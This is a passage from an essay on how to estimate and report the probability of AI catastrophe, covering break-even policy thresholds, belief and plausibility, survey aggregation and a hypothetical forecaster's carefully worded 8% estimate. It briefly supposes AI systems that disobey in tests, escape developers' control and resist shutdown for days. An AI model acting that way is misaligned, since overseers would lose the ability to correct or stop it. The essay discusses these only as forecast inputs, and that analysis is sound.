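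Price answers the complaint that AI probabilities lack data by arguing that engineers often have to work with rough, disputed figures, because doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights were lost, so the engineers were much closer. However, the engineers had designed and tested the shuttle's parts, while nobody has yet built the superintelligence that researchers are worried about.

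He is less convincing on how low the limit should be. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, around 1 in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to the whole species. He doesn't say what a flight corresponds to. It could be a year, a new model or the entire development of AGI. With about 100,000 flights a day, that rate still means more than three serious accidents a year.

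With a bar that low, anyone could block anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price replies that this objection doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". But Narayanan and Kapoor say those estimates have no basis, so the reply won't persuade them.

### When a rough figure is enough

Justifying a policy may require only that the risk is above some level. *The basic argument for AI safety*, another online essay, says that a reasonably uncertain person should assign at least a 1% chance to superintelligence within five years, and argues from this for caution. One reader objected that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the starting probability for any particular decade should be tiny.

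That objection would have been stronger before AI began to improve so quickly. But the essay's step from "we can't be sure" to "at least 1%" is unreliable in general. titotal calls it humility bias. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes, and thinks it arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, might put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. Scientists estimate it at about 1 in 14,000, which makes his figure about 700 times too high. People can know little about a subject and still have good reason to think something very unlikely. An argument for a minimum of 1% therefore needs evidence about AI as well as an admission of ignorance.

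*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026) avoids saying how likely extinction is. Gowers, a mathematician, agreed to join a scientific advisory panel for a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety, because he doesn't know how worried to be and the stakes are high. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, that would save more than eight million lives on average. He must mean 0.1 percentage points. Reducing a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself would lower it by only 0.01 percentage points and save about 820,000 lives. He isn't proposing legislation, and either reduction would be well worth some mathematicians' time.

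For a law, a legislator can work backwards to the *break-even probability*, above which the measure is worth its cost. Take two measures against the risk that AI kills all eight billion people by 2100, with invented costs and effects. A duty to report incidents would cut the risk by a thousandth and do as much harm as 1,000 deaths. It is worth having if

p × 0.001 × 8 billion > 1,000,

which is true for any p above 0.0125%. A long pause in development would cut the risk by a quarter but cost 10 million lives by delaying new medicines. It is worth having if

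p × 0.25 × 8 billion > 10 million,

which means a p above 0.5%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament (0.38%) and the median AI expert (3%) should both support the reporting duty. They should disagree about the pause. For the first measure the dispute over p(doom) makes no difference, and for the second it decides the question.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if the legislator also counts everyone who might ever be born, the loss becomes so large that almost any probability justifies almost any measure. Pascal's wager has the same problem, since an infinite reward outweighs even the smallest chance that God exists. Counting even a hundred times as many people lowers the break-even probability for the pause to 0.005%, and then the superforecaster should support it too. How many future people to count is an ethical choice that a forecast can't settle.

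The calculation also needs an estimate of how much the measure would reduce the risk, which is just as speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. If they're right, the pause isn't justified at any p, even 50%. Much of the disagreement about a ban may therefore be about its effects, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

Another reader of their essay thought this problem was fatal. One can estimate how likely an asteroid is to hit if nobody does anything, but AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. This shows that a single overall figure is a poor guide to policy, but a forecaster can still give two, one with a particular law in place and one without it.

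### Belief and plausibility

Lohn offers an option between giving a probability and refusing to give one. It comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that keeps ignorance separate from chance.

Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1/3, because one of the three faces you've seen has a star. But you know of only one star among all six faces, so the evidence in favour supports just 1/6. Lohn calls this *belief*. The *plausibility* of a star is whatever the evidence hasn't ruled out. It is 4/6 here, because the three unseen faces could all have stars too. Belief and plausibility differ because of the unseen faces. If you had seen all six, both would equal the probability.

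For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4/6 |
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
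| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Two experts could both tell a senator that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 25%, but for different reasons. The first claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome depends on chance, with a catastrophe less likely than not. The second has almost no evidence either way and can't rule a catastrophe out. The senator might respond to the first by comparing the costs of different precautions, and to the second by funding research.

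Two groups could even have the same belief in catastrophe and probabilities 250 times apart. If C is 0.0005 for both, an N of 0.4995 gives a probability of 0.1%, and an N of 0.0015 gives 25%. The groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn doesn't think the real sceptics and worriers are like this, because each group seemed to have its own positive reasons for its view, but nobody had asked them.

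So he recommends that policymakers go on asking for a probability and add two questions:

1. How strong is the evidence that this will happen?
2. How strong is the evidence that it won't?

An expert can also answer them as degrees of certainty. Lind, for instance, might say 5% and 45%, leaving 50% for what she doesn't know. Her probability is still 10%, but the senator now knows how incomplete her knowledge is. An answer in words is still useful, because public statements of p(doom) seldom include an answer to the second question. The IPCC's ratings of evidence and agreement serve a similar purpose without arithmetic.

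Lohn's formula has two problems. It assumes that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones. If you instead gave each unseen face an even chance of having a star, the probability for the die would be 5/12 and the second expert's would be about 50%, so the two experts would no longer agree. The formula also produces certainty when all the evidence points one way, even if there is almost no evidence. An expert with a C of 0.001 and an N of 0 would have a probability of 100%.

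Specialists also disagree about how to combine experts' beliefs. If one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and both count the rest as ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because each adds some evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If both instead count the rest as belief that there will be no catastrophe, two popular methods, Dempster's rule and Yager's rule, give 4.2% and 3%. These methods require the experts to have independent evidence. Combining the beliefs of experts who have read the same papers requires a different method, which gives something closer to an average. Lohn admits that the choice of method can produce strange results and that no method is always best.

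The hardest part is using the answer in a decision. A probability has an obvious use, as the pause and the reporting duty showed, but with a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997, the expected deaths could be anywhere between 8 million and almost 8 billion. A cautious legislator will look at the plausibility and a sceptical one at the belief, and no settled rule exists for choosing between them. Plausibility is also high for anything nobody understands, so it has the same weakness as "cannot be ruled out". A newspaper could easily report that an expert called AI catastrophe "99.7% plausible", and readers could mistake that for a probability.

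Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that people have less practice with them than with probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly complain that he has replaced one made-up number with two. The questions are still worth adopting because they don't depend on the mathematics.

### Which uses survive

The objections to giving a number barely apply to private and technical uses. Researchers who write down probabilities can catch their own inconsistencies, see which step they disagree about and notice when they change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to this practice, which works even if every number is a guess.

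A speaker can also give a number, such as "more than 10%", to support the modest public claim that they don't consider the risk negligible. Calling the risk "serious" leaves that unclear. But the number has to be presented as the speaker's opinion, because Valentine's objection applies in full once a newspaper prints "there is a 10% chance".

Threshold arguments still work when all the estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point, which is most likely for cheap measures. For expensive measures, a p(doom), whether high or low, isn't enough to decide the matter, because the estimates fall on both sides of that point, nobody can show which forecasters to trust, and the measure's effect is also disputed. A government that wants a ban will have to argue for it from the evidence about how AI behaves and who can control it.

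Small differences between the estimates of people or groups, such as 5% against 10%, don't mean much. Neither do very small figures, because no track record could yet show that someone who says one in a million is better at estimating these risks than someone who says 1%.

Harford describes a large mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. The forecast may well have been right, but the company hadn't considered whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a minister who somehow learned that the true risk was exactly 7% still wouldn't know whether to worry about a stolen model, an engineered virus or a slow loss of control.

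## How a forecaster should report an estimate

Helen Marsh, a hypothetical researcher who tests models at an AI company, thinks there is an 8% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. She also thinks further study could move her estimate anywhere from 2% to 20%. Even if she reports this carefully, somebody will probably shorten her statement, so she should choose wording that stays true when shortened.

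Most of the advice for forecasters comes from other fields. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, often publishes its experts' personal probabilities for things nobody has measured. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) sets out EFSA's rules for doing so. Granger Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* (2014) summarises what he had learned from years of *expert elicitation*, which means drawing carefully reasoned judgements out of experts, often as probabilities.

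### Reaching the figure

Morgan warns that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it. The further a question moves from tested scientific models towards the behaviour of people and societies, the more he doubts that anyone has predictive expertise. Whether AI kills a tenth of humanity depends heavily on what companies and governments do, so Marsh can't claim such expertise. She can still give her opinion, as long as she doesn't present it as a finding. Morgan's paper of the same year, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, recommends using experts' judgements to supplement other evidence.

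A forecaster should start with the extremes. Morgan gives the example of asking a colleague how long the drive to the airport could take, at most, in normal traffic. The colleague says 45 minutes, then remembers a 60-minute drive that ended in a missed flight, and settles on 65. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who begin with one number tend to stay too close to it.

Even careful people choose ranges that are too narrow. Morgan cites 21 studies, with more than 10,000 questions in total, in which this happened. Morgan also cites a case from physics, where for over two decades the published margins of error around the recommended speed of light did not include the value physicists now accept. Marsh has much less evidence than those earlier physicists had, so she should probably widen whatever range she first thinks of.

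A forecaster should also write down her figure before looking at anyone else's, then ask a colleague to challenge it. Morgan often brings along a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can say when an expert's answer conflicts with published work. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the work, but more often the expert has a reason for discounting it, and that reason is worth recording.

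### Event, horizon and condition

A survey on bird flu in Issues in Science and Technology defined its event exactly, so respondents were all answering the same question. They estimated the probability that the H5N1 virus would become "an efficient human-to-human transmitter" within three years, defined as spreading through at least two generations of human infections.

Marsh decides to count deaths that people cause deliberately with AI's help. Excluding them would make her event easier to analyse, but a reader who sees "AI kills more than a tenth of humanity" won't know about the exclusion. For the same reason, she publishes a separate figure of 1% for extinction, which reporters who want that number can use instead of her 8%.

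A forecaster can give the horizon as a date or a number of years. "Within 24 years" sounds natural in conversation, but it refers to a later date if someone repeats it in 2028. "By the end of 2050" keeps its meaning, and it avoids the confusion between "the next decade" and "this decade" that led so many reports to misstate Evan Hubinger's estimate.

She could also attach a condition to her estimate. She puts the risk at 12% if governments don't restrict advanced AI and 4% if they do, and thinks the two cases equally likely, so her overall estimate is 8%. The conditional figures are more useful to a legislator, who is deciding whether to restrict advanced AI. But people often leave out the condition when they repeat a figure, and 12% without its condition would overstate her overall estimate by half. She therefore leads with the 8%, which has no condition, and gives the other two figures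 to people who ask.

### A point, a range or a distribution

A single number is easy to quote but sounds more certain than it is. A range alone can lead people to focus on one end. In two experiments that Hart and colleagues review, about a fifth of participants focused on an extreme value, and Axios did much the same when it changed Elon Musk's 10–20% to "as high as 20%". A range also has no clear meaning unless the forecaster says how likely the answer is to fall inside it.

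Marsh could instead follow Hubinger and give only a minimum, such as "more than 5%". According to Hart and colleagues, "more than" draws attention to the event happening, and most people guess a figure close to the boundary and suspect that the forecaster thinks the probability is rising. Many readers may therefore have taken Hubinger's ">10%" to mean "a little over 10%, and going up", though he said neither.

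A full probability distribution contains the most information, but few people can read one. In experiments, people asked to find the mean of a plotted distribution tended to point to its peak.

The best compromise seems to be for forecasters to report a number and say how firm it is. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) argues that someone who is unsure of an estimate should give the number they have and add its *resilience*, or how far they would expect it to move with more thought, because blurring it into "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" loses information. Someone at 37% might say that another hour of thought would probably change the figure by a factor of two.

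A forecaster's likely mistake is false precision. A stranger who hears "12.4%" will assume the speaker has studied the subject, whatever the speaker adds afterwards. Hart and colleagues recommend no more than one or two significant figures in most cases. Marsh, for example, can say 8% rather than 8.3% or "roughly 10%".

Her range then describes where her own estimate might end up. Suppose she imagines six months of full-time study and expects the following:

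| Her estimate after six months | How likely she thinks this is |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 3% | 25% |
| 6% | 30% |
| 11% | 25% |
| 26% | 10% |

There is an 80% chance that she ends up between 2% and 20%, and the mean of the possible estimates is

0.1 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.25 × 11% + 0.1 × 26% = 8%.

The forecaster's present estimate has to equal the mean of the estimates she might reach after further study. If she expected study to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. She thinks there is a 65% chance that study would lower it, but the less likely increases would be larger.

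In six months, the forecaster can check whether her estimate stayed within the range she predicted. This tests only how well she predicted her own opinion, but it is one of the few parts of a catastrophe forecast that anyone can check soon.

### Mean and median

The median of Marsh's possible estimates is 6%, not 8%. For an event that would kill at least 800 million people, that is the difference between 48 million and 64 million expected deaths. EFSA tells its staff to write "central estimate" instead of "best estimate", and to say which kind they mean. A 2022 essay by the health economist Alex Bates, *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, shows how much can depend on which kind a forecaster uses.

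Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The respondents gave a probability for each of six steps from the invention of AGI to an existential catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second and so on, and multiplied the six together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

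The simple mean of the results was about 9.6%, but just over half of them were below 3%. The essay leads with 1.6%, an average calculated by multiplying odds instead of adding probabilities, which gives more weight to very low results. It argues that "means are misleading" and that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

A newspaper could report either "AI risk is nearly 10%" or "AI risk is probably below 3%" from the same data. The mean is 9.6%, but as in the AI Impacts surveys, a few very high results pull it up. About 5% of the simulations put the risk at 50% or more, and those contribute at least 2.5 percentage points of the mean. Someone deciding whether to take a precaution still needs the mean, because it includes the small chance that the risk is very high.

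Part of the gap also comes from mixing different people's answers. Suppose one expert gives 10% to each of two steps, so 1% overall, and another gives 90% to each, so 81% overall. Their overall estimates average 41%. Drawing each step's answer at random from either expert gives four equally likely results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The mean of these is 25% and the median is 9%, an estimate neither expert would accept. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the mean rose from 9.6% to about 17.3%.

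Marsh should report the mean as her probability and put the median in a longer record. If experts have very different ideas of how the world works, Morgan would show the range of their views instead of combining their estimates.

### Likelihood, confidence and words

The IPCC and the intelligence agencies ask for a confidence level as well as a likelihood, but EFSA advises against giving a confidence level for an overall conclusion. Hart and colleagues explain that "low confidence" has no formal definition of the kind that probability has, so they want experts to express as much of their uncertainty as possible in the probability itself.

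That works well for a quantity like the number of infected animals, because greater ignorance produces a wider distribution. It works less well for a single event, where a forecaster who knows little and one who knows a lot can both arrive at 8%. Marsh can meet EFSA's objection by expressing how firm her estimate is as a range with a probability attached. She keeps the phrase "low confidence" for her full record, where she has room to explain that it doesn't mean "improbable".

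The forecaster doesn't need to describe her probability with a word such as "likely". Morgan reports that when members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on "likely", the minimum probability they gave for the word varied by four orders of magnitude. Her 8% is "very unlikely" on EFSA's scale but falls in a gap between terms on the British one. If an editor insists on a word, she should put the number first, as in "8% (very unlikely)", because English speakers interpret the pair more consistently in that order. She should also leave out "about", which people interpret differently.

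She should probably break EFSA's rule that communicators express probabilities as percentage certainty in the more likely outcome. Her statement would become "I am 92% certain that AI will not kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050", which turns a warning into a reassurance. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that no study had tested this format. The word "certain" is meant to show that the figure is a judgement, but "My guess is 8%" shows that just as clearly.

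### What the figure rests on

Marsh reached her 8% by adding the probabilities of two routes to disaster, 2% for deliberate misuse and 6% (80% × 25% × 30%) for loss of control. The table shows how the total would change if she replaced one number at a time with the lowest or highest value she finds plausible.

| Judgement | Her figure | Plausible range | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable enough AI exists in time | 80% | 60–95% | 6.5–9% |
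| If so, people lose control of it | 25% | 5–65% | 3–18% |
| If so, more than a tenth of humanity dies | 30% | 15–60% | 5–14% |
| People kill that many with AI's help | 2% | 0.5–5% | 6.5–11% |

Publishing this shows critics that the argument is mostly about whether people will keep control of AI, although the forecaster could keep it private to avoid giving people another number to misquote.

Marsh can also use the table to work out what would change her mind. Her answer needs to be more specific than "new evidence." She could say that she would lower her estimate to about 4% if researchers found a control method that held up for two years in independent tests, and raise it to about 15% if an AI system escaped its developers' control and they couldn't shut it down for days. Morgan has experts sort cards that each name one factor, first by how strongly the factor affects the answer and then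 by how much it adds to their uncertainty. The two orders can differ. For example, Marsh's total depends heavily on whether capable AI will exist, but she is fairly sure it will, so that factor adds little to her uncertainty.

A listener also needs to know how far Marsh's figure is independent of other people's. She wrote down 12% before she read any surveys, then revised it to 8% after seeing that superforecasters and many experts gave lower figures. Someone who counts her 8% as fresh support for those surveys is partly counting the surveys twice. She should publish both numbers, as Geoffrey Hinton did in 2024, though the press may report only one, as it did with his.

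Finally, she should disclose that she works for an AI company and owns shares in it. Some people will then dismiss her estimate without considering it, but they would have better reason to dismiss it if they found out later. She shouldn't argue about which way her interest biases the estimate. Alarm about AI might attract investors or lead to rules that hurt the company, and readers can judge that for themselves.

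### The NUSAP scheme

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz devised a notation that holds much of this information. NUSAP stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Costanza and Funtowicz (1992) applied it to environmental figures of every quality, from statistically valid estimates to informed guesses. Marsh's estimate would look like this:

| Part | Marsh's entry |
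|---|---|
| Numeral | 8 |
| Unit | Percentage probability that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, as judged in December 2026 |
| Spread | 2–20%, with 80% probability, after six months of study |
| Assessment | Low confidence, and possibly pessimistic, because her job is to look for failures |
| Pedigree | 3 out of 16 |

The *pedigree* describes how the forecaster produced the number. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, gives an example scoring table for emissions data, with four criteria each scored from 0 to 4. Marsh might give herself 1 for how closely her evidence matches the event, since laboratory tests of disobedient models are only weakly related to mass death. Her empirical basis is "educated guesses" and her method's reliability is unknown, so each of these scores 1. Nobody has checked the result against independent data, so validation scores 0.

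The pedigree would distinguish Marsh's guess from the rocket engineer's 10%, which would score near the top. But it can also be misused, because people are poor judges of their own methods, and a reporter could mistake "3 out of 16" for a probability of 19%. PBL recommends asking several experts to score the same number and showing where they disagree. AI forecasts would also need their own criteria, since the existing ones were not designed for unprecedented events.

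According to PBL, neither spread nor pedigree is enough by itself to measure quality. A weakly supported input does little harm if the answer barely depends on it. Marsh's dangerous input is the 25% chance of losing control, because it is weakly supported and strongly affects the answer.

### The full record and two short versions

EFSA writes for three levels of reader, from people who see only a headline to specialists. Marsh can do the same with a full record, a statement for testimony and a post. Her record contains everything she has decided so far:

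| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a period of five years. Deliberate killing by people with AI's help counts. My figure for extinction is 1%. |
| Horizon | By the end of 2050 |
| Condition | None. My figure is 12% if governments don't restrict advanced AI and 4% if they do. |
| Probability | 8% (a mean; the median is 6%) |
| Firmness | 80% chance that six months of study would leave my figure between 2% and 20% |
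| Confidence | Low, because there are no past cases and no accepted theory. This describes the evidence, not the probability. |
| Basis | 6% from loss of control (80% × 25% × 30%) and 2% from misuse |
| Independence | I wrote down 12% before reading other forecasts, and 8% afterwards. |
| Whose view | Helen Marsh's, not her employer's |
| Interests | I test models for an AI company and own shares in it. |
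| What would change it | About 4% if a control method survives two years of independent tests; about 15% if developers can't shut down an escaped system for days |
| Date | 1 December 2026, first version |

Her first draft for testimony is:

*I estimate an 8% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. This is only a guess, because there are no past cases to go on, and six months of study could easily move it to 2% or to 20%.*

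Her post is:

*My guess is an 8% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, though more study could easily move me to 2% or 20%.*

### Removing one clause at a time

Marsh can test each version by deleting a clause and asking what a stranger would conclude. The testimony gives these results:

| Deleted from the testimony | What a stranger would conclude |
|---|---|
| "I estimate" | The risk is an established 8%. |
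| "more than a tenth of humanity" | Nothing, because the sentence no longer makes sense. A writer has to put something in its place, often "everyone". |
| "by the end of 2050" | The 8% covers all of the future, or perhaps the next few years. |
| "only a guess, because there are no past cases" | She calculated the 8% from data, but the data are poor. |
| The range | She is guessing, but wouldn't change her mind much. |
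| The whole second sentence | She has a firm estimate and presumably a method behind it. |

The last deletion is the most likely and the most damaging, because it removes three qualifiers at once. The equivalent cut does less damage to the post, because the words before the comma still present the figure as a guess. Deleting "my guess is" from the post does as much damage as deleting "I estimate" from the testimony, but a reporter who attributes the figure to her has to supply a verb, and "guesses" is the obvious one.

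The full record holds up best of all, because a missing row leaves a visible gap, but hardly anyone will quote it. Of the two versions that people might quote, the post misleads least. Marsh can improve the testimony by moving "guess" into the first sentence, along with her employer. She can also change "will kill" to "will have killed", so that the sentence sounds unfinished without its date:

*I test models for an AI company and own shares in it, and my guess is that there is an 8% chance that AI will have killed more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. There are no past cases to go on, and six months of study could easily move my figure to 2% or to 20%.*

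No wording survives a list that prints only "Marsh: 8%". For that she needs a page that the list can link to.

### After publication

The record should stay at one permanent address, with a short sentence at the top for people to copy. When Marsh changes her mind, she should add a new dated version and leave the old one visible. This makes her changes of mind easy to mock, and a formal page can make a guess look official. Without such a page, though, someone may date her figure to when they looked it up, as happened with Shane Legg's 2011 answer.

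Marsh should explain every revision. Hart and colleagues report that people treat a revised forecast as a trend. An event seems closer if its probability has risen from 20% to 30% than if it has fallen from 40% to 30%. If Marsh moves from 8% to 12%, many readers will expect 16% next, so she should say what changed her mind and that she doesn't expect a further rise. She should write "from 8% to 12%" rather than "50% higher", because relative changes sway people even when they also see the absolute figures.

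When someone misreports a forecaster's estimate, the forecaster can send them a corrected sentence to paste in. A wrong event, deadline or name matters more than a missing range, and is easier to get corrected because it is clearly a mistake. The organisers of the LEAP survey changed their report after outside readers spotted a misdescribed figure.

A live question is harder because "What is your p(doom)?" doesn't specify an event or a date. Marsh can answer with the sentence from her post, which takes about ten seconds to say. Even the longer testimony fits within the 30-second limit Chuck Schumer set in 2023. If the interviewer suggests a different event or date, she should repeat her own instead of saying "more or less, yes", as Hinton did in 2025. She should also decline to give a percentage for a metaphor, such as one about tigers.

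A forecaster may prefer not to answer. If she has no settled figure, she shouldn't invent one just because an interviewer asks. EFSA's experts have to say explicitly when they can't assess a probability, and a result that could be anywhere from 0% to 100% counts as "inconclusive". Saying this is better than saying nothing, because others may respond to silence by supplying their own guess. A forecaster could say, "I can't give a meaningful probability. I think loss of control is possible, nobody has a reliable way to prevent it, and I'd want companies to show independent test results before they go further." Someone who has a figure but won't share it should say that instead, since "I can't" would be untrue.

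### Objections to the procedure

Qualified statements can still get attention, although some campaigners will say that people ignore them. The trial of press releases described earlier found no large loss of coverage from adding a caveat, and several headlines about Hubinger kept his ten-year horizon. Hart and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who saw a temperature range with a stated probability were more willing to issue a weather warning than people who saw a single forecast. Weather is more familiar than AI catastrophe, so the experiment is only weak evidence about AI estimates, but it counts against the idea that uncertainty always makes people hesitate.

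A better objection is that bare numbers cause useful alarm. Hubinger's post helped to alarm politicians in a way that years of careful reports had not, and it might have spread less with a range and a list of assumptions. Someone who thinks the danger is close may think the alarm is worth a few wrong deadlines. But Jacob Coxon's posts, which had no number, spread at least as dramatically. A forecaster who wants to raise the alarm can describe the danger and say that nobody has a plan for it. A forecaster who adds a percentage without giving its basis may later have to explain, as Hinton did, that it wasn't really a prediction.

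Others object that withholding numbers is paternalistic because it assumes the public can't cope with them. That is a fair complaint about an expert who has a figure and hides it. In research that Hart and colleagues cite, people wanted full information about uncertainty as soon as experts had identified it. But an expert who gives the number and withholds the range is also deciding for the public what it can handle.

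Marsh also has no equivalent of the IPCC's review process or an intelligence agency's editors. Nobody will check her work or penalise a newspaper that shortens it. An employer or a research institute could host such records and provide forecasters with a reviewer. Until one does, most people won't fill in 12 fields for a remark on a podcast, but they can still say "my guess", name the event and give a year, which adds only a few words.

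### Which rules have experiments behind them

Hart and colleagues state whether each of their rules rests on evidence or on reasoning. The table does the same for the procedure here.

| Rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Use a number rather than only a word | Many experiments |
| Put the number before the word | Experiments in English; other languages may differ |
| Avoid "about" and similar words | Experiments |
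| Give both ends of a range, not just "more than" | Experiments on how people read "more than", but none comparing it with a full range |
| Ask yourself for the extremes first | Research on how people cling to a first number |
| State the event, horizon and condition | Reasoning, and many observed errors |
| Say how likely the range is to be right | Reasoning |
| Separate likelihood from confidence | Judgement, on which institutions disagree |
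| Say how far more study would move the figure | Reasoning; apparently no test on the public |
| Disclose independence and interests | Judgement |
| Keep a dated reference page | Judgement |

Even the rules with experimental support rest on limited evidence. Most participants were students or other easily recruited members of the public, and only four of the studies in EFSA's review tested the kinds of people it regularly advises, such as decision-makers and campaign groups. Few of the studies covered subjective probabilities of single events, which is what Marsh is reporting. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also found that, for almost every choice about how to obtain experts' judgements, the recommended option lacked empirical evidence.

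Some of the untested rules are easy to defend without an experiment. Forecasters should give a date, for example, because readers can't recover one that was left out. It is less certain that forecasters should say how firm their estimates are, because readers might take "2% or 20%" as a sign that Marsh doesn't know what she is talking about, or remember only the 20%. The experiment suggested earlier for Hubinger's figure could also test this if some participants saw a version with a range.
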